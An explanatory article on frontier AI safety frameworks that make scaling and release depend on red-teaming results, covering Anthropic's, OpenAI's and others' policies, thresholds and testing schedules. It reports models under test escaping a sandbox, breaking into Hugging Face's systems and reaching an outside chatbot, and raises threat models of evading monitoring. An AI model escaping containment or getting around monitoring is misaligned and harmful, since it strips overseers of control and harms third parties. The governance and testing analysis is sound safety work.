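# Making AI Scaling and Release Depend on Red-Teaming Results

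## From promising to run tests to promising to act on the results

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a system to find out what harm it could do or how its protections fail. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) red-team new models before release, using their own staff, outside specialists and, increasingly, other models. Since 2023, several developers have also promised to act on the results by withholding the model, adding protections or halting the training of more capable ones. Such a promise is usually called a conditional commitment, or an if-then commitment, and generally takes the form "if testing shows X, we will do Y, and until then we will not do Z."

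The term "red team" comes from military war games, which in the United States set blue teams against enemy red teams. Computer security specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular network. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a report on a workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, traces this history and describes the term's meaning as less clear in AI. To many people, an AI red team is a group of testers who try to make a language model produce outputs its developer does not want.

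Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has supplied a harmless example. It put a modified Claude, which staff named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees goaded Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A newsroom later got its own Claudius. According to a journalist's account in To Vima, it gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". Anthropic's red team had designed the experiment as a stress test, and ordinary conversation was enough to make the system fail.

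### Capabilities and safeguards, scaling and release

The shop's customers were looking for ways around a working system as users encountered it. That is close to safeguard red-teaming, which tests whether attackers can get past the protections around a model as its developer would deploy it. Capability red-teaming, by contrast, tests what a model could do for a harmful purpose without those protections.

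The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes much the same distinction and specifies when each kind of test happens and what it is for. Testers look for a model's maximum capability after it has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds guardrails. They may train it further or give it extra software to reach that maximum, and the developer uses the result to work out which protections the model needs. Once those are in place, testers attack the model, mostly with carefully worded prompts, and the result informs the decision to deploy. The Forum also describes "uplift studies", in which one group of people gets the model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps in making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much the model helps.

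Safeguard tests and capability tests can give opposite answers about the same model. Suppose a model has expert knowledge of pathogens but refuses every question about them. A safeguard test would find no danger. A capability test that stopped at the refusals would also find no danger, but it would be wrong, because someone who stole the model could train the refusals away. In practice, people blur this distinction. CSET notes that they often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, the effort to find out what a system can do.

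Developers make two separate decisions based on such tests. The first is whether to scale, which means building a more capable model with more training computation or better algorithms. The second is whether to release a model, including who may use it and in what form. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) divides the risks along similar lines. Deployment risks come from people using a model, including the company's own staff. Containment risks come from possessing a model, since someone might steal it or, more speculatively, it might escape during internal use. A developer could therefore have good reason to stop training a model it never meant to sell, or to withhold one that was safe enough to keep on its own servers.

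Release also comes in degrees. A company can shut down an online service, but it cannot recall a model whose parameters it has published for anyone to run.

### The White House commitments: a promise to test

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to red-team new models, internally and externally. The companies agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, models copying themselves, and societal risks such as bias. They also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of adversarial tests done to evaluate whether the model was fit to deploy. Both commitments applied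 only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

None of the eight commitments covers what a company must do after a bad result. A company could red-team a model, find that it gave real help towards a biological weapon, and release it anyway without breaking any of them. It might not even have had to publish the finding, because the reports had to cover dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure was responsible. The introduction mentions a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them, but the White House spelled that duty out as testing, outside testing, risk assessment and publication. A company that published an alarming result and released the model anyway would be under some pressure to explain itself, but nobody had the job of making it do so. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon,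 Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted at the time that the companies had accepted some third-party oversight, without any detail on who would audit them or hold them accountable. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

A developer that promises to red-team a model for safety is promising to measure its safety, but CSET observes that listeners often take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. A carmaker that promises only to crash-test every new car can sell cars that fail without breaking its promise. A promise not to sell any car that fails would require the same tests, but would also commit the carmaker to acting on the results.

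### Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy: a promise not to proceed

Two months later, Anthropic promised to act on test results in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic credited the idea partly to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's document, defines an RSP as a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops where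 dangerous capabilities appear and continues where they don't, so the two sides don't have to settle their disagreement first. But METR granted that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient by themselves.

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophic risks, by which it meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the loose pattern of the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens:

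- ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no such risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous ability. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic placed Claude 2 here.
- ASL-3 covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to replicate themselves.
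- ASL-4 and above Anthropic left undefined, with a promise to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

Capability tests determined a model's level. Anthropic deliberately ignored refusal training at this stage because it judged that someone could almost certainly undo it for less than one per cent of the model's training cost. Each level required containment measures, mainly security against theft, before Anthropic trained a model of that level, and deployment measures before anyone inside or outside the company used it.

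A bad capability result raised the standard that Anthropic had to meet, and Anthropic had to stop only if it could not meet it. The company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level, and it planned tests at set intervals during training to detect when this happened. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. When the British government later asked AI companies for their safety policies, Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It defended the design by arguing that if a company must do safety work before it can scale further, it has a commercial reason to do that work.

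For release, the deciding test was red-teaming with the safeguards switched on. Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts, working with prompt engineers, attacked the deployment thoroughly and failed to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. They had to cover at least cybersecurity and extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic expected each topic to take at least many dozens of hours of work by specialists in that threat, rather than students or generalists. The testers also had to try every form of access on offer, including further training and downloaded weights if customers would have them. Anthropic admitted that passing might be difficult or impossible in those cases, which comes close to ruling out open-weight release of an ASL-3 model.

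In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted its promise with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", and the policy itself has nearly the same phrase. Anthropic did not apply the phrase to the White House commitments, but it had signed them in July and they fit the description. It wrote in the policy that its ASL-2 measures overlapped substantially with those commitments. The refusal to proceed after a failed red-team exercise begins at ASL-3.

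Anthropic described how strict the test was in several ways that don't quite match. In its summary of the policy, it promised not to deploy ASL-3 models "until thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". In the announcement, the bar was any "meaningful" risk of catastrophic misuse, and in the detailed rules it was information that "significantly enables" such misuse. Taken literally, the summary sets a very high bar, while the other wordings require someone to judge what counts as meaningful or significant. The detailed rules are probably the best guide to what Anthropic intended. Even under that looser standard, a company that made this promise could not ignore a serious finding and still claim to have kept it.

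### From one company to sixteen

The British government took up the idea within weeks. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, it asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. The guide lists nine processes. One is red-teaming and other model evaluations, which many leading companies had already committed to in July. The first on the list, "responsible capability scaling", was new. Under this process, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each, and then reassesses the risk that remains once those mitigations are in place.

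The guide says that if tests show a model has reached a threshold before the agreed mitigations are ready, the developer should be prepared to pause training runs or reduce access to models already in use. The developer might warn customers beforehand that this could happen, and should tell the relevant government authorities that the model has reached the threshold. The guide did not commit developers to any of this. The government called it a potential menu and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies.

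The promise to act on the results came at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, according to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It would develop and deploy its models further only if it assessed that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could keep the risk below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish frameworks explaining all this by the following summit,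 in France in early 2025.

The Seoul promise covers both scaling and release, and it takes the if-then form that Anthropic had adopted eight months earlier, but its link to red-teaming is looser. The Seoul text mentions red-teaming in an opening paragraph on best practices, apart from the thresholds, and says only that risk assessments should consider test results "as appropriate". Anthropic had named a test and promised not to deploy a model that failed it, whereas a Seoul signatory promised to stop if it concluded that a risk was intolerable, using thresholds it had set itself with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company could therefore receive an alarming red-team report and still decide, without breaking the letter of its promise, that the risk was below its threshold.

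Reactions at the time were still warm. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), METR founder Beth Barnes welcomed the agreement to set "red lines". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio singled out the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until the companies can make them safe, and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany a voluntary promise.

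In February 2026 Anthropic, the first developer to promise to act on test results, dropped its pledge to pause. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's lead since 2023.

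## What a conditional commitment must specify

A company could promise "if testing shows X, we will do Y" and keep that promise without changing any of its plans. It could choose an easy test, interpret an unclear result in its own favour, count the protections it already has as Y, or rewrite the promise shortly before the result arrives. To prevent this, the commitment must specify the danger it addresses, the test, the threshold, the required response, the time by which the response must be in place, who decides, and when the company may change the promise or set it aside.

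### Karnofsky's tripwire

METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies started from the protections a developer already had. In a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, started instead from one dangerous ability, which he called a tripwire. He asked what protections a developer would need before it could safely hold a model with that ability.

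Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to misuse it, but the model would in effect give such an adviser to anyone with access. A model reaches the tripwire if its coaching can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes this person as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. He suggests that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 per cent.

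If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). The storage rule is more demanding, because a developer that may not keep a model cannot finish training it. Karnofsky therefore expects the developer to pause when it sees warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire.

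Like METR, he argues that people who disagree about how soon a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who think the ability will arrive next year can expect serious protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than the tests. He adds that a company with such a commitment can work backwards from its own forecasts and start building protections years before it needs them.

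This works only if both sides accept that the test settles the question, which has proved difficult. When Anthropic reviewed its own policy in February 2026, it reported that preset capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It also found that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. The disagreement about when the danger would arrive therefore continued, now over whether it already had. Even so, Anthropic credits the commitment with pushing it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests.

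Karnofsky had expected some of this, writing that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire ability completely, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent may never find the approach cautious enough. He also thought the approach was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and expected auditors, industry standards and eventually regulation to take over from voluntary promises.

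### The danger and the test

A usable description of misuse states who would get help, with what, and compared with what. "We will guard against severe misuse" gives testers almost no guidance on what to measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which refers to meaningful help that lets a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The date is important because a company that compared each new model with its previous one might find only a small difference every time and never cross the threshold, however much its models had improved since 2021.

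Even an experienced company can struggle to describe a danger precisely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, to make a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, more than two and a half years after its first policy, to match the danger more closely. A precise description is also narrow, so it leaves out other dangers. Karnofsky grants that the most important risks may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

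A promise to "evaluate models for dangerous capabilities" has a similar gap, because a short quiz would satisfy it. Karnofsky ranks the possible tests from most informative to most practical:

- In the ideal experiment, novices with basic equipment and the model would try to make and release a real weapon, and a control group would try without the model. Nobody can run this.
- Researchers could instead have novices carry out comparable laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. This is feasible but slow and expensive.
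- They could also put a human expert on the other end of a chat window, in the role of a future AI, to learn where novices get stuck. The transcripts then supply questions for quick automated tests.
- Cheapest and most common are tests of whether a model can answer questions about biology or chemistry.

Question tests are easier than the task people worry about, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to give good weapons advice. A model that does well may or may not give good advice, so a commitment that relies on these tests must state whether a high score leads to a harder test or to immediate safeguards.

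The commitment must also state how hard testers will try to elicit the model's capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic checked its compliance with the first version of its policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that it probably had not underestimated its models by much. Still, a company can run the tests it promised and get a reassuring score because the testers didn't try hard enough to find out what the model can do.

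### Where to draw the line

Anthropic had to clarify a threshold in version 3.0 of its policy within six weeks of releasing it in February 2026. The threshold was for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic had described it as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic settled on the rate of progress.

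The current text includes a worked example in which developers, in a normal year, use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. "Double the rate" therefore means an 81-fold gain in a single year, whereas a reader who simply doubled nine would expect 18. Under the looser wording, two honest people could have disagreed about whether the same year's progress had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

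A threshold also needs a rule for unclear results. OpenAI chose caution in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A company that waited for positive proof would have responded more than three weeks later. Karnofsky suggests building this caution into the rule by triggering the response when tests indicate that the tripwire is near.

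An exact number does not help if nobody can measure it. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for model growth between tests. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It had used observation and rough predictions instead.

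### Capability, residual risk and marginal risk

Developers can set thresholds on what a model can do, on the risk that remains after safeguards, or on the risk the model adds to what already exists. These measures can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 in 1,000 without capable AI, and a new model with no protections would raise it to 5 in 1,000. That model exceeds any sensible capability threshold. If safeguards remove three quarters of the added risk, the yearly chance falls to 2 in 1,000, and the model's residual risk is 1 in 1,000.

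Now suppose that a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. The chance is 5 in 1,000 before the new model appears, and an attacker gains nothing from a second one. The new model's marginal risk is therefore close to zero, so by this measure the newcomer could release it without safeguards. The rival could then make the same argument about its own model, even though the two models together have raised the chance by 4 in 1,000.

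Most developers chose capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. One advantage is that a company can measure a capability before it has built safeguards, and so learn whether it needs them. Another is that testers have something definite to look for. To estimate residual risk, a company also has to judge, mostly by guesswork, how many people will attack, how skilled they are, and how well society's other defences work. Karnofsky notes, for example, that strict controls on DNA synthesis might prevent a biological weapon even when the maker has expert advice.

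Capability is only a proxy for risk, however, because the same model poses very different risks behind a well-guarded service and as a free download. Developers therefore use capability to trigger a response and residual risk to judge whether the response is good enough. OpenAI, for instance, will not deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is close to the Seoul commitments, which set the limit directly on residual risk.

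Meta's thresholds depend on marginal risk less explicitly, because they are defined by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a model that helps with a weapon is under the threshold if another available model helps just as much, so each rival's release would loosen the standard. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed comparison with 2021.

Anthropic's 2026 policy now allows arguments from marginal risk but adds requirements for using them. The company must report the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If it considers the risk from the industry's models high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also explain how it compares with competitors, what the benefits are, and what it has done to press for regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight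 body, must both approve. Anthropic allows such arguments because, it says, if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic concedes in the same document that the situation "has not yet arisen".

### The response and its deadline

Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, has the development team apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. The team could decide that a weak filter is appropriate. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, also left the choice of safeguards open. Karnofsky pointed out that Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, had not tied specific protections to each capability level and would choose them case by case.

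A commitment is firmer if it states what the safeguards must achieve and how someone will check it. Karnofsky, like Anthropic in its first policy, would make approval depend on a red team trying and failing to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI asks for "robust and effective" safeguards but doesn't define a passing result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

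Anthropic has moved away from detailed requirements for future models because it says it cannot yet specify which tests or protections they will need. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It is more concrete about the weapons threshold that its models have already reached or come near, where it promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. Outsiders can in principle compare a new filter with an old one to check this.

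The deadline can be a stage of development or a time limit. "We will strengthen safeguards as our models improve" sets no deadline, so it lets a company train and release a model before strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model with High capability before deployment, and for one with Critical capability during development, even if the company never means to release it. For alarms raised during training and testing, OpenAI sets a time limit, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under a promise to "investigate promptly", the activity would presumably continue until somebody proved there was a problem.

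Exact deadlines also produce embarrassing breaches. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and said the extra time had improved the tests. It then extended the limit to six months. The extension may have been sensible, but because the original commitment gave a number, anyone could see that Anthropic had missed its limit and then loosened it.

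A company can also set a precise target without making training or release depend on it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic reached the target on 6 October 2026. The target specified a date, a measure and a comparison group, but Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals, "not hard commitments". If it had missed this one, it would have had to report the failure but could have continued training and releasing models.

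### Who decides, and who can change the rules

A conditional commitment must specify who makes the decision. If it says only "We will determine whether the risk is acceptable", "we" could mean a safety researcher, a product manager or the board. Anthropic names its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, so employees and outsiders at least know whom to hold responsible.

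These details matter less if the company can easily rewrite them. Developers often call their frameworks living documents, and Anthropic's had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were improvements, such as the clearer research threshold. Others are harder to judge from outside. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its level for models that could substantially help with catastrophic misuse. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. That same month, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, so it relaxed the requirement just as it had to meet it.

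A company can make its commitment harder to change by specifying who must approve changes, how much notice the public gets, and which reasons count. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. It commits to trying not to lower its roadmap goals simply because it cannot meet them. Karnofsky would also let companies include an escape clause for when a rival without such commitments is about to overtake them.

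### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy dates from July 2026. OpenAI's last numbered version is its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The entries for the other five developers follow METR's comparison as it stood in December 2025.

| Developer | Trigger | Required response | Halting training | How far the wording binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3.4) | Described abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections; publish risk reports | Promises delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead; otherwise would "strongly consider" a pause | Firm on reports and procedures; safety goals are "not hard commitments" |
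| OpenAI (2) | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | Yes | "Do not deploy" is firm; "sufficiently minimize" is open |
| Google DeepMind (3.0) | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Security and deployment mitigations | Yes | In the 2024 version, "additional protocols" could replace a halt |
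| Meta | Model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Mitigate the risk or stop development | Yes | "Will stop", if Meta judges that it cannot mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | Rating from low to critical on each tracked capability | Mitigations suited to the rating | Yes | Ratings are for "informing decisions" |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | "Appropriate safeguards" | No, only deployment | "Will apply", but "appropriate" is open |
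| xAI | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Safeguards and security measures | No, only deployment | Lists measures xAI "may utilize" |

xAI shows most clearly that precision and commitment are separate. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, which ought to make it easy to tell when a model has crossed a line. But xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may" use. Meta has a vaguer trigger and a stronger verb.

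METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include deployment protections, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven mention drawing out a model's full capability during tests. Without that step, the other promises can rest on scores that understate what the model can do. METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was, so an unqualified promise to stop counts the same as a heavily qualified one. Eight out of twelve is therefore far too optimistic an estimate of the share of companies that would actually stop training.

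The count is also out of date for Anthropic. METR used the version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company summarised as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic's promise to delay has been much narrower since February 2026. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop, in a list of its failings discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it would be without any policy.

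In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 that explains how it meets new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

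OpenAI's reported practice has since gone beyond its 2025 text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. The company had also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

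EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to address how fast AI research proceeds, in addition to the safeguards for each model.

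## Testing during training and deciding whether to keep scaling

By the time a model is ready to release, its developer has already trained it, stored its weights and probably let staff use it. Testing only then is too late for the most dangerous abilities. As Karnofsky pointed out, a developer that cannot safely store a model has to stop before it finishes training it. That requires tests during training and a rule for acting on the results.

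### Danger before release

Theft is the most obvious danger, because the developer's filters and account bans do not apply to a stolen copy. Anthropic designed its 2023 security standard for ASL-3 models so that criminal and terrorist groups would be unlikely to get the weights and states could get them only at significant expense.

A model can also do harm while the company's staff are using it. An employee might misuse it, or the model itself might cause damage while working as a programmer inside the company's systems. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned about models that are skilled at hacking and can work for long periods without direction. If such a model could get around sandboxes and monitoring, OpenAI might lose the ability to track and limit every other risk.

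Testing itself can go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI tested models without their usual guardrails inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models used a software vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards cut most connections between its training environments and the outside world, but kept a few for functions such as logging and authentication. When it had AI agents attack the remaining services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. In September another model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

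In 2023, Anthropic judged that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to defeat even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights, so the company's early containment rules focused mostly on preventing theft by people. OpenAI's accidents suggest that developers also need to plan for a model escaping, and to do so before they test how capable it is.

### Anthropic's spacing rule

Models keep improving while testers work, so a developer has to decide how often to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months regardless of compute growth.

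Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a company doubles the computation it uses and also finds a training method that gets the same result from half the computation, its effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through model performance, for example cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

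Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that reaching the real threshold would take about six times as much effective compute as reaching the first warning sign.

The worst case for this rule is a warning sign that appears immediately after a test:

| Effective compute | What happens |
|---|---|
| C | Testers find no warning sign |
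| Just above C | The model gains the ability they were looking for |
| 4C | The next test detects it |
| 6C | The model is expected to become dangerous |

Training could therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 (6C ÷ 4C) between detection and danger. If the warning sign had appeared just before 4C, the danger would not arise until nearly 24C, and the factor would be almost six.

Anthropic intended this margin to let training continue safely while testers worked. How long it lasts depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic later defined its threshold for AI research using an example of a normal year in which effective compute grows ninefold. If growth is steady, a 1.5-fold increase takes a little over two months at that pace. At double the pace it takes a little over one month, which leaves almost no slack if a round of tests lasts a month. A single large training run could use up the margin even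 faster.

The margin can also disappear without any more pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose that after the test at 4C, engineers give the model better software tools and train it further on specialised tasks, and that this improves it as much as doubling its training computation. It now performs like a model at 8C, past the 6C at which the danger was expected in the worst case. Any improvement worth more than a 50 per cent increase in computation would use up that margin. Someone who stole the model could make such improvements too. The three-month rule was meant to catch these gains, which don't show up in a count of training computation.

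All of this assumes that the buffer really was sixfold, and Anthropic conceded in 2024 that its methods could not establish that with confidence.

Anthropic has since loosened its testing schedule. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, it carried out a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months' worth of further training and better elicitation methods. It counted these improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect. Testers were ideally to finish within about a month. If someone discovered a powerful new prompting technique just after one assessment, the next result might therefore be about seven months away, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered an earlier assessment.

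There is a reasonable case for testing every six months instead of every three, since Anthropic's tests had benefited from the overrun in 2024 and a thorough test may well catch more than two hurried ones. But even a thorough test doesn't cover improvements made after it ends. Instead of using a fixed buffer, Anthropic now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available techniques improved by a surprising amount. If a model fell just short of the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

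OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar measure for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, with the levels based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy loss, so it measures the same thing on a different scale and has the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures.

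### Jumps between tests

A spacing rule works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly gradually with effective compute, and they may not. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky himself expected that changes in capability could be fast and hard to predict. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, makes the same point about single training runs. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its training compute and data only approximately, and a model can surprise its developers halfway through a run.

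Simple arithmetic explains some jumps in test results. A cyberattack might have ten steps, all of which must succeed. If success at one step doesn't affect the next, a model that manages each step 80 per cent of the time completes the whole attack about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, that rises to about 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent, to about 60 per cent. Testers who record only completed attacks will see a weak model at one test and a dangerous one at the next, even though the model has improved steadily at each step.

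Developers can test for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. In 2025, Anthropic did this for automated AI research. It tested whether a model could complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own, and treated a model that couldn't as safely below the research thresholds. This method depends on the company correctly guessing which abilities come first. If a model can develop the dangerous ability without first developing the easier ones, the test gives no warning.

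A developer could also test more often. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher safety levels might need a test at every doubling of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, that would raise the worst-case margin from 1.5 to 3. It would also double the testing, from three rounds to six over a 64-fold increase in effective compute. These rounds are awkward to run because a half-trained model has not yet learned to follow instructions, and testers have to give it some of that training before they can learn much about what it can do.

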